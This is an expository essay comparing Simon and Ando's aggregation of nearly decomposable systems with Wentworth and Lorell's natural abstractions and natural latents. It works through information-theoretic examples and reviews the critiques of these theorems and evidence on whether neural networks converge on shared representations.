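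### What the theorem leaves open

This example illustrates one of the main objections in Chan, Lang and Jenner's review. The theorem describes an infinite limit, but useful abstractions apply at finite distances and times. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The block summarizes the four-state chain very well for predictions ten steps ahead, though it doesn't matter in the theorem's limit. Wentworth accepted this objection and later added that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

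The reviewers also objected that the theorem does not show that the surviving summary is small. For example, a line of people who copied a million-digit number without error would pass on all of it. Wentworth conceded that his earlier claim that low-dimensional summaries at a distance were "basically proven" was too strong. Whether only a few quantities survive depends on how much noise and chaos the actual world contains, which is an empirical question.

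Leon Lang, one of the reviewers, has separately argued that much of the theorem is nearly a tautology. The first half says that the best estimate of the source, given a layer, contains everything in that layer that helps to estimate the source. The second half says that the estimates must eventually settle, because a quantity that can only fall and cannot go below zero must level off. Neither half identifies the familiar summaries Wentworth has in mind, such as pressure or temperature, and Lang saw no general way to find them. This is a fair description of the mathematics, though the theorem does narrow the search by ruling out any summary that neighbouring layers do not share. Most of the work of finding the summaries is still left to whoever studies a particular system.

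Lang also notes that the theorem addresses the opposite problem from summarising a nearby object. The theorem fixes one target, M<sub>0</sub>, and considers what increasingly distant layers reveal about it. In summarising, the object is fixed and the distant things to predict vary.

In a single chain, a forecast of layer n + 1 from the source depends only on the forecast of layer n, so the number of details of the source that matter cannot grow with distance. But an object influences its surroundings in many directions, and different details may matter in each. Wentworth's later definition of redundant information was meant to cover every direction. Redundant information is whatever information about a large collection of variables survives when each one is repeatedly redrawn at random given the values of the others. He sketched an argument that this information contains the Telephone summary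 for any choice of nested blankets, but Chan, Lang and Jenner could not confirm that the sketch can be made into a proof.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) replaced the long chain with two observations, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, which may be far apart in space or time. A latent is a variable in someone's model that helps explain the observations. It satisfies mediation if X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given the latent. It satisfies redundancy if either observation alone is enough to work out the latent. A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent.

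For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, since someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. Temperature does both for well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Any one chunk is enough to measure the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the positions of the molecules in one chunk from those in another.

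The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, and Λ′ can be worked out from either one alone. Any information X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> share must be in Λ, or they would not be independent given Λ. Λ′ consists entirely of information they share, so Λ determines Λ′.

The argument also works when the conditions hold only approximately. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Let ε<sub>1</sub> be the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows X<sub>1</sub>, let ε<sub>2</sub> be the same for X<sub>2</sub>, and let ε<sub>med</sub> be the information that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> still share given Λ. Then consider someone who knows Λ and wants to know Λ′:

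1. Learning X<sub>1</sub> as well would leave at most ε<sub>1</sub> of uncertainty about Λ′.
2. X<sub>1</sub> can remove at most ε<sub>med</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> of uncertainty, because X<sub>2</sub> determines Λ′ to within ε<sub>2</sub>, and X<sub>1</sub> reveals at most ε<sub>med</sub> about X<sub>2</sub>.
3. The uncertainty before learning X<sub>1</sub> is therefore at most ε<sub>med</sub> + ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>.

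Wentworth and Lorell use one number for both redundancy errors, so their bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so the mediation error is zero. Given the second batch, only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the first majority, because the two majorities are likely to differ only if the coin is nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

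The bound gets worse as the number of observations rises. Treating a thousand rolls of a die as separate observations gives a poor guarantee about its bias, because each roll alone provides little information about it. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as the other gives a much better guarantee.

### Translation between two models

Wentworth and Lorell asked when one agent can be sure of translating a concept into another's terms. The two might be people from different cultures, a human and an AI system, or scientists before and after a change of theory. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> but explain the connection between them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. If Alice's also satisfies redundancy, the theorem applies with Bob's latent as the mediator, so Bob's latent determines hers,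 and she does not have to know anything else about how he thinks.

Natural latents are the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could choose either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's latent determines the other's.

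The proof assumes that Bob's latent fully explains the connection between the two observations, and that he and Alice divide the world into the same X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. It does not show that real minds meet these conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect natural latents in minds. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a mind with limited capacity has reason to store it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a mind that must cope with faulty inputs has reason to rely on it.

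The guarantee also doesn't account for how hard the translation is. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised this problem for the earlier theorems with the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores Alice's variable in scrambled form, his version completely determines hers, but nobody could feasibly translate it back. Wentworth agreed that the theory needs to cover how minds represent concepts as well as what information the concepts contain.

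### Why exact natural latents are rare

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X<sub>1</sub> always equals some function of X<sub>2</sub>, and the two observations are independent given the value of that function. Information theorists have studied the first condition since 1973, when Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) explains their definition as the highest-entropy variable that can be computed from either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> alone. If the data fall into clusters and either observation reveals the cluster, this variable is the cluster's label. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (2026) notes that this common information is often very small.

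The four-state chain shows why. Let X<sub>1</sub> be the state at one step and X<sub>2</sub> the state at the next. If c = 0, both states always lie in the same block, so the common information is 1 bit. If c is even slightly above zero, the common information is zero, because a system now in B1 may have been in A1, and X<sub>2</sub> no longer determines the earlier block with certainty. The exact definition treats a one-in-a-million leak between blocks the same as a large one. In Courtois's terms, only a completely decomposable chain has a block label that is exactly common. For a nearly decomposable chain, the useful question is how large the errors are.

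### The block as a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell do not cite Simon or Ando, but one of their examples is a Markov chain with separated timescales. They suppose that over T steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the other becomes nearly independent of its initial value. The first component should then be an approximate natural latent between the initial state and the state T steps later. It satisfies redundancy because both states reveal it, and mediation because the two states are nearly independent given its value.

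In a nearly decomposable chain, the block is the component that stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell give no numbers for this example, but we can calculate the errors for the four-state chain with c = 0.002. Let all four starting states be equally likely, and let the latent be the starting block, which carries 1 bit. The starting state determines this block exactly, so the redundancy error is the uncertainty about the block that remains given only the state at time T. The mediation error is the information that the starting state and the state at time T share once the starting block is known.

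| Steps T | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Total information shared by the two states (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.19 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.0003 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.00002 | 0.56 |
| 350 | 0.81 | 0.000004 | 0.19 |

After one step, the block is easy to recover but is a poor mediator. A system that started in A1 is probably still there, so the starting state helps predict the next one even when the block is known. By step 10, the system has probably not left its block, but its position inside the block depends little on where it started, so the recovery and mediation errors are both small. By step 350, about a quarter of the systems are in the other block. The mediation error is negligible, but the later state gives little information about where the system started.

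If each error can be at most 0.1 bits, the block qualifies from T = 2 to T = 13, around the start of Ando and Simon's short-run equilibrium. The fast eigenvalue sets the beginning of this window, and the coupling c sets its end. Cutting c to 0.0002 leaves the beginning at T = 2 and moves the end to about T = 130. With c = 0.2, there is no window, because the two errors always add up to at least about 0.6 bits.

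The limit of 0.1 bits is arbitrary, and the redundancy error is sensitive to rare crossings. At T = 10, the error is already 0.08 bits, although the system is in the other block only about 1 per cent of the time. Ando and Simon's approximation remains accurate long after the window ends because it uses the aggregate matrix to follow the exchange between blocks. The requirement on a natural latent is stricter because the latent has to keep its value from one observation to the other.

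Translation here means that one agent's latent approximately determines another's. Suppose Alice uses the starting block as her latent for T = 10, and Bob uses the final state. His latent determines hers to within 0.08 bits, which is exactly the theorem's bound for a perfect mediator. If Alice instead used the complete starting state, Bob's latent would leave about 1.08 bits of uncertainty about hers, because it contains almost no information about which of the block's two states the system started in.

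The grouping by number, which puts A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, fails the test. After ten steps, the final state carries almost no information about the starting number, so the redundancy error is almost the full 1 bit. This grouping is exactly lumpable, but Simon's blocks meet the natural-latent conditions better.

Chan, Lang and Jenner asked whether clearly separable levels of abstraction exist at finite distances, or whether each level changes gradually into the next. For Markov chains, the answer depends largely on the spectral gap. In the four-state chain, the shared information drops quickly from 2 bits to about 1, then takes hundreds of steps to fall much further. The insulated row of 100 cells has no such spectral gap, so no particular distance separates one level from the next.

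### The choice of parts

Natural latents depend on how someone divides a system into X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Chan, Lang and Jenner made this criticism of Wentworth's earlier definitions, and it applies here too. Suppose two particles are always together, either both at position 1 or both at position −1. Each position determines the other, so the two positions share 1 bit of information. But a physicist could also describe the pair by their average position and the distance between them. The distance is always zero, so these two variables share no information.

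Wentworth replied that locality determines the right division. Physical interactions connect neighbouring patches of space and time, and the senses take in one patch after another, so no ordinary observer would start with variables that mix several distant patches. How an observer describes a patch internally does not affect the information that patch shares with the others. The reviewers were not fully persuaded, because physicists routinely describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it.

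This objection applies less strongly to the Markov-chain example. Its two parts are the whole system at two different times, so the observer has to choose T but not the blocks, which follow from the conditions.

### Theorems and counterexamples from 2025 and 2026

Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a weaker condition, the stochastic natural latent. Once one observation is known, the other must add no information about the variable, but neither has to determine it. For example, suppose the variable combines the block label of a completely decomposable chain with the result of a private coin toss. Neither the first state nor the last reveals the toss, so the variable is not redundant in the strict sense. It still meets the weaker condition, because once one state is known, the other adds nothing about the toss or the block.

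In this case, dropping the coin toss leaves a natural latent that satisfies the strict, deterministic definition. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured more generally that any approximate stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one with a comparable error. Stochastic latents are easier to detect in data, so a proof would make the theory easier to apply. In 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with the deterministic latent's errors at most nine times as large as the stochastic latent's.

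The proof relied on a result in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to that result, if two observations contain nearly the same information about a variable, redrawing the variable using only one of them would increase the error at most ninefold. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, and then a family of cases in which the growth has no limit. They traced the mistake to a step that shrank all the relevant probabilities by the same factor and then used an approximation for nearly equal distributions. Shrinking 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.0002 and 0.0001 makes the difference between them tiny, but one is still twice the other, and the approximation needs a ratio close to 1. Wentworth and Lorell checked the counterexample and accepted it.

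The conjecture still looked true. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports a numerical search in which the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026, Lorell proved the conjecture for two observations with the help of large language models, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. His proof gives a factor of 1,771. Others have since reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number. The factor cannot be lower than about 1.95, because a known example reaches it.

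With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.096 bits. If the stochastic error is 0.01 bits, the bound rises to 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information in a two-block label. The theorem shows that a stochastic latent can be replaced by a deterministic one in principle, but for now it gives useful guarantees only for very accurate latents.

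A natural latent is also a single variable shared by all the observations, so it cannot by itself represent several levels of a hierarchy. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows a separate latent for every subset of the observations. In one illustration, 36 points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. One latent describes the shape that all the clusters share, and each group and each cluster has its own latent describing its centre. A good condensation attaches each piece of information to exactly the observations it affects, so that describing any subset of the points takes little more information than those points contain.

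Two perfect condensations of the same observations agree in a weaker sense than two natural latents do. Each variable in one is a function of the corresponding variable in the other and the variables above that one. For example, the corresponding variable might be the centre of a cluster, and the variable above it the centre of the cluster's group. Every natural latent gives a simple condensation with one shared variable, so the agreement between natural latents is a special case.

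## What the two arguments assume and what each adds

Ando and Simon, like Wentworth, concluded that a few numbers can stand in for a lot of detail. But they started from different premises than he did, and their conclusion means something different from his.

| | Ando and Simon | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| What must be weak | Coupling between blocks, compared with interactions inside them | Information about fine detail, after many layers |
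| Starting point | A division into blocks and the equations of motion | A probability distribution over chosen parts |
| Meaning of "far" | Later, after the blocks have settled | Beyond many intermediate layers, in space or time |
| Conclusion | Aggregate variables predict slow behaviour | One agent's latent determines another's |
| Measure of error | Difference between predicted and true state, of order ε | Bits of remaining uncertainty |

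Weak links have opposite effects in the two arguments. In Simon's building, weak links preserve the differences between rooms, while strong links even out those within each room. In Wentworth's argument, noise wipes out details as they travel from one place to another, and whatever survives needs protection, such as a conservation law or a very large number of copies.

The theorem about weakly coupled blocks holds for every starting state, whatever anyone knows about it. A natural latent depends on a probability distribution, and so on what the observer already knows. Once someone has measured the temperature of a gas, they learn almost nothing about one chunk of it by examining another, so for them only a trivial latent remains, although the gas hasn't changed.

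For this reason, the translation theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell also found that nearly the same predictions are not enough. Suppose Alice thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that two disks contain identical copies of a billion random bits, and that otherwise both are blank. Bob is certain that both are blank. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million. But the disks' shared content, which is a natural latent, carries about 1,000 bits on average under Alice's probabilities and none under Bob's.

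The disks will almost certainly be blank, and Alice and Bob will then agree about them. The theorem still fails because an average number of bits gives a lot of weight to an unlikely event that carries a lot of information. Ando and Simon's error measure has the opposite weakness, since it can be tiny even when the proportions inside a nearly empty block are badly wrong.

### Two rooms with unrelated temperatures

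Suppose two rooms of equal size share a well-insulated wall and lose no heat to the outside. Someone heated each room independently, and each has settled to an even temperature. Simon's theory applies immediately, because the two averages are enough to predict both rooms' temperatures for days.

However, the rooms have no informative natural latent. Any variable that can be determined from either room's temperature alone must be constant, because the two temperatures are independent. By the approximate version of the theorem, a variable that can be determined from each room to within 0.05 bits can carry at most 0.1 bits of information, because a constant mediates perfectly between independent rooms.

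This changes as heat crosses the wall. If the two starting temperatures were equally uncertain, the correlation between the rooms is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), where r is the share of the initial difference that remains. The correlation is 0.6 when half the difference remains and 0.98 when a tenth remains. In the end both rooms have the same temperature, which can be measured in either one. A single number then describes the whole building, and there is no longer any reason to treat the rooms as separate blocks.

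With other choices of parts, Simon's aggregate variables do meet Wentworth's conditions. A few hours after the heating starts, a room's average temperature is a natural latent over its cubicles, because it can be determined from any one of them. The pair of room averages is a natural latent over the building's states at nine and ten o'clock.

### A magnet below its critical temperature

A magnet well below its critical temperature is strongly coupled, but any large patch of it shows the direction of magnetisation. In the exact solution of the two-dimensional Ising model, about 96 per cent of the atoms' magnetic moments point in the majority direction at 88 per cent of the critical temperature. Apart from this shared direction, correlations between moments fade over about two atomic spacings.

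Two patches of 100 by 100 atoms lie 50 atoms apart in a magnet that was equally likely to end up magnetised in either direction. Each patch reveals the direction almost with certainty, and once the direction is known, neither patch helps to predict the other. The direction is therefore a natural latent that carries almost exactly 1 bit. Neighbouring patches are not weakly coupled blocks, because the links between them are as strong as the links inside them.

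Simon's theory can still describe the magnet if the blocks are sets of configurations instead of sets of atoms. One block contains the configurations in which most moments point up, and the other those in which most point down. To get from one block to the other, a large magnet has to pass through configurations with a long boundary between up and down regions, and such a boundary takes a lot of energy to form. The magnet therefore hardly ever crosses, so the Markov chain over its configurations is nearly decomposable. The aggregation theorem applies to this chain even though the magnet doesn't fit Simon's picture of weakly linked parts.

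An early simulation by Wentworth also shows that strong links can produce a shared summary. He generated 1,000 random variables, each the sum of its own noise and random multiples of about 5 per cent of the earlier variables, and examined 100 of them. When the multiples were very small, the variables were nearly independent. When the multiples ranged up to 0.3, a single shared pattern accounted for about 99 per cent of the correlations. The simulation tests the effect of link strength but not of locality, because any variable could depend on any earlier one.

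### Many rolls of one die

Rolls of a die do not influence one another, so the coupling between them is zero. They can still share information because they have a common cause, the die's weight distribution.

Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of fair dice and loaded dice, and a loaded die shows a six a quarter of the time. The best guess about a die's type is right about 54 per cent of the time after one roll and about 99 per cent of the time after 500. The type of die is therefore a good natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the next 500, but a poor one between two single rolls.

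Simon's theory does not explain the resemblance between the two batches if the rolls are the only variables, but it can if the type of die is also a variable. The states then form two unconnected blocks, and each block reaches local equilibrium after a single roll. But someone must already know about the hidden variable to include it. Wentworth's conditions apply to the rolls alone, so a statistician with records of many dice could use them to look for such a variable.

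### What Simon's argument adds

Simon's theory fills a gap that Nate Soares found in Wentworth's work. Soares had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and he thought Wentworth's goals and intuitions were better than his theorems. He reviewed several of them, including a generalised form of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem from statistics. It applies when a short summary always contains everything in a growing collection of data that is relevant to some unknown quantity, and it restricts the data to a convenient family of probability distributions. Soares objected that the theorem assumes a short summary exists, when what needs explaining is why such summaries are so common.

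Observations that all depend on one number may still have no short summary that keeps all their information about it. For example, if a lighthouse flashes in random directions and someone on a long, straight shore records where each flash lands, all the positions depend on the point on the shore directly opposite the lighthouse. But the average of 1,000 positions estimates that point no more accurately than a single position does, and no short summary keeps all the information the full list contains about the point. For coin flips, the number of heads does keep all the information the flips contain about the coin's bias. Wentworth agreed that his theorems did not explain why short summaries exist.

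Ando and Simon derive their summary, the block totals, from weak coupling instead of assuming that a summary exists. Their derivation explains why short summaries exist in one class of systems, but it doesn't cover the lighthouse or the die.

Simon's theory also lets us use the eigenvalues of a nearly decomposable chain to predict when its blocks become useful summaries and how long differences between them last. The natural-latent conditions apply to one pair of observations at a time, so each new interval needs a new check.

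The aggregate matrix also takes little computation. Wentworth's original plan required calculating what can be learned about one part of a system from a distant part. For a wooden chair, that means listing every combination of states of many small patches of wood, and *Natural Abstractions* notes that the list grows exponentially with the number of patches. With 10 states per patch, 20 patches have 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. Wentworth hoped the Telephone Theorem would make the calculation easier by allowing a search for quantities that neighbouring layers share. Courtois's method avoids the problem by solving each block separately, but only if someone has already found suitable blocks.

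Finally, Simon gave reasons to expect weakly coupled parts, including his watchmaker parable and the fact that atoms use up their chemical bonds. These reasons are strongest for molecules and weaker for organisms and societies. Locality helps explain why most details do not travel far, but not why the world contains cells, molecules and other separate objects with stable properties.

### What Wentworth's argument adds

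Wentworth's conditions don't require weakly coupled blocks or linear equations, and they apply even to systems that don't change. For example, measuring a few windows of an office building is enough to predict the width and tint of the rest, because they came from the same design, and no heat or force has to pass between them.

Soares criticised an earlier version of this idea, Wentworth's theorem about redrawing variables at random, because it held only for infinitely many variables, while real objects such as windows are finite in number. The natural-latent theorem partly answers this criticism because it applies to as few as two observations and includes explicit error terms.

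Wentworth mainly adds a claim about agreement between minds. The natural-latent theorem addresses whether someone with a different theory would also have to track a room's average temperature, provided that both people make the same predictions and each has a theory that fully explains the connection between the parts. The aggregation theorem does not address this question.

This could help explain why some scientific concepts survive a change of theory. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a concept is sure to carry over, as Newtonian gravity carries over to general relativity in the appropriate limit. Temperature is a simpler example. Many late eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Physicists later abandoned caloric but kept temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is a natural latent over distant chunks, so any later theory that explains why the chunks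 agree has to contain it in some form. There was no similar guarantee for caloric, which nobody could infer from each chunk.

Soares used a gas to show how far agreement might extend. Suppose an observer with incomplete knowledge of the starting positions wants to predict the velocity of one numbered particle after a long time. The best possible prediction is a standard probability distribution that depends on the average energy. More intelligence does not help unless the observer also has enough data and computing power to follow practically every collision. Any ordinary observer who predicts as well as possible therefore has to use energy or something equivalent. Soares hoped that concepts like "tree" and "window" would turn out to be natural in a looser version of this sense, but Wentworth's theorems did not persuade him that they are.

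### Whether learners use these summaries

Neither theorem shows that a learner will use the summaries it describes. Ando and Simon's theorem shows that room averages are enough for forecasts over hours or days, but they don't help someone who wants to know whether a cup of tea will cool in the next five minutes. The natural-latent theorem shows that a suitable latent can be translated, but an agent may never have formed it.

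*Natural Abstractions* points out that no theorem yet shows that selection or training leads many kinds of mind to similar abstractions. Soares suspected that the world contains very many natural abstractions if the definition is loose enough to include windows. A mind's structure, training and goals might then strongly affect which ones it attends to. For example, a glazier and a burglar may both understand windows well but keep track of different facts about them.

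Studies of animals suggest that very different brains can extract similar information and organise it differently. *Natural Abstractions* cites research that found individual neurons in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques that respond to particular orientations, such as the tilt of an edge. These neurons form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of some animals but not others.

The evidence from artificial networks is also mixed. Different image networks often learn similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But in 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on tasks from group theory, a branch of mathematics, and found that the networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order, even when they had the same design and received the same data in the same order.

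Humans are more consistent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could mean. This is good evidence that humans share many concepts, but their similar brains, bodies and surroundings could explain why.

It is unclear which findings would refute the hypothesis, because it concerns "many" or "most" minds and Wentworth has not settled which ones. His working answer, according to *Natural Abstractions*, was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". This definition is so loose that a supporter could say a network with unfamiliar concepts falls outside the class. The hypothesis would be easier to test if its supporters specified the class of learners and the environment before looking at the results.

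### Whether the parts are natural

Both theorems also depend on how someone divides up the system. In his slides, Wentworth wrote that people can "pick the chunks" of the world so that the summaries are low-dimensional. This is weaker than claiming that the world comes in chunks with small summaries. If any choice is allowed, low-dimensional summaries are easy to find. For example, an atom on Earth and an atom in another galaxy share almost no information, so they need almost no summary. For a choice of chunks to be interesting, the summary has to be both small and informative, and different people would have to make the same choice independently.

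Soares raised a related problem, using windows as an example. If the concept "window" consists of whatever one can infer about a window from all the others, someone first has to know which objects are windows. He was not sure whether this circularity was fatal. It might not be, because a learner could start with a rough group of objects, find what they share, remove those that don't fit and repeat. But the final group could depend on the initial one.

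Wentworth's locality argument rules out parts that mix distant patches, but it does not choose among sensible alternatives. For example, a building can be divided into cubicles, rooms or floors, and all three divisions respect locality.

Simon's theory has the same gap, but it is easier to close because a program can find the blocks from the transition rates. The program still needs a list of states, and a biologist who leaves an important molecule out of that list may get blocks that do not exist in the cell.

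### Tests on neural networks

In his 2021 project, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth called the hypothesis "mainly an empirical claim". He planned to calculate the abstractions in simulated systems, train models on those systems and see which abstractions the models learned. He hoped eventually to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the abstractions in any environment. Almost two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that there had been no major test. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and that the effects came mostly from a few images that the network had misclassified or barely got right.

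Most recent evidence comes from work on a different idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite their research as evidence that modern networks develop common internal representations.

To compare a language model with an image model, researchers take a set of captioned pictures. The image model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the language model does the same with each caption. The researchers then check whether pictures with similar lists also have captions with similar lists.

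Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores tend to rise with network size even if the networks share nothing. Some scores increase with the length of the lists of numbers being compared. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances of a high score.

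To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the score each time. They set the zero point at the level that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.4 and the real score is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and image models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better networks agree more about which items are neighbours, but not more about overall structure or exact distances.

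In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that this comparison mixed two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on numerical relations such as distances. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the 1,023 links that join all 1,024 items with the shortest total length, then counted how many links the two networks had in common. After the same correction, this agreement also generally increased with model size. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the neighbour measure was 0.968.

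They then gave each shared link a weight that shrinks as the difference between the two networks' distances for it grows. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 on the mildest setting, 0.39 on a setting ten times as strict and less than 0.0001 on one a hundred times as strict. On these settings, the neighbour score fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value, and the global score to 83, 35 and 5.5 per cent. We would expect roughly these figures if distances typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent. The tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened. A study by You and colleagues found the same pattern with video and text.

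The poor agreement on distances does not count against Wentworth's hypothesis. Suppose one network stores a temperature and another stores its cube. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees are evenly spaced, but their cubes, 1,000, 8,000 and 27,000, are not. Each number still determines the other, which is all the translation theorem requires. The theorem does not guarantee the agreement on neighbours, because a network could store the same information in scrambled form and put similar items far apart. That agreement is therefore an encouraging sign that translation between networks may be feasible in practice, not just possible in principle.

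But neither experiment tested for natural latents. The researchers compared two networks' representations of whole pictures and captions. They did not divide a system into parts or check whether a variable satisfied mediation and redundancy.

Shared training material could also explain the agreement. These networks learned from pictures and text that people made, mostly about things that people notice, so they could resemble one another whether or not the world itself favours those concepts. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), a theoretical study of machines that turn sequences of inputs into outputs, describes the extent of convergence as unclear, though most results suggest that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge. It also describes the multitask hypothesis, that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one.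 If that hypothesis is right, broader training should leave networks with fewer ways to differ.

Wentworth's 2021 plan would avoid the problem of human-made data, and Simon's building would suit the plan. Researchers could simulate the heat flows, train networks of several designs to predict cubicle temperatures a few hours ahead, and check whether each network's internal state contains the room averages and little else. They could then repeat the experiment with room walls that conduct heat as readily as the partitions between cubicles. If networks of every design represented the room averages in the first building but not in the second, the dynamics would be a better explanation than the shared culture of the people who supplied the data.
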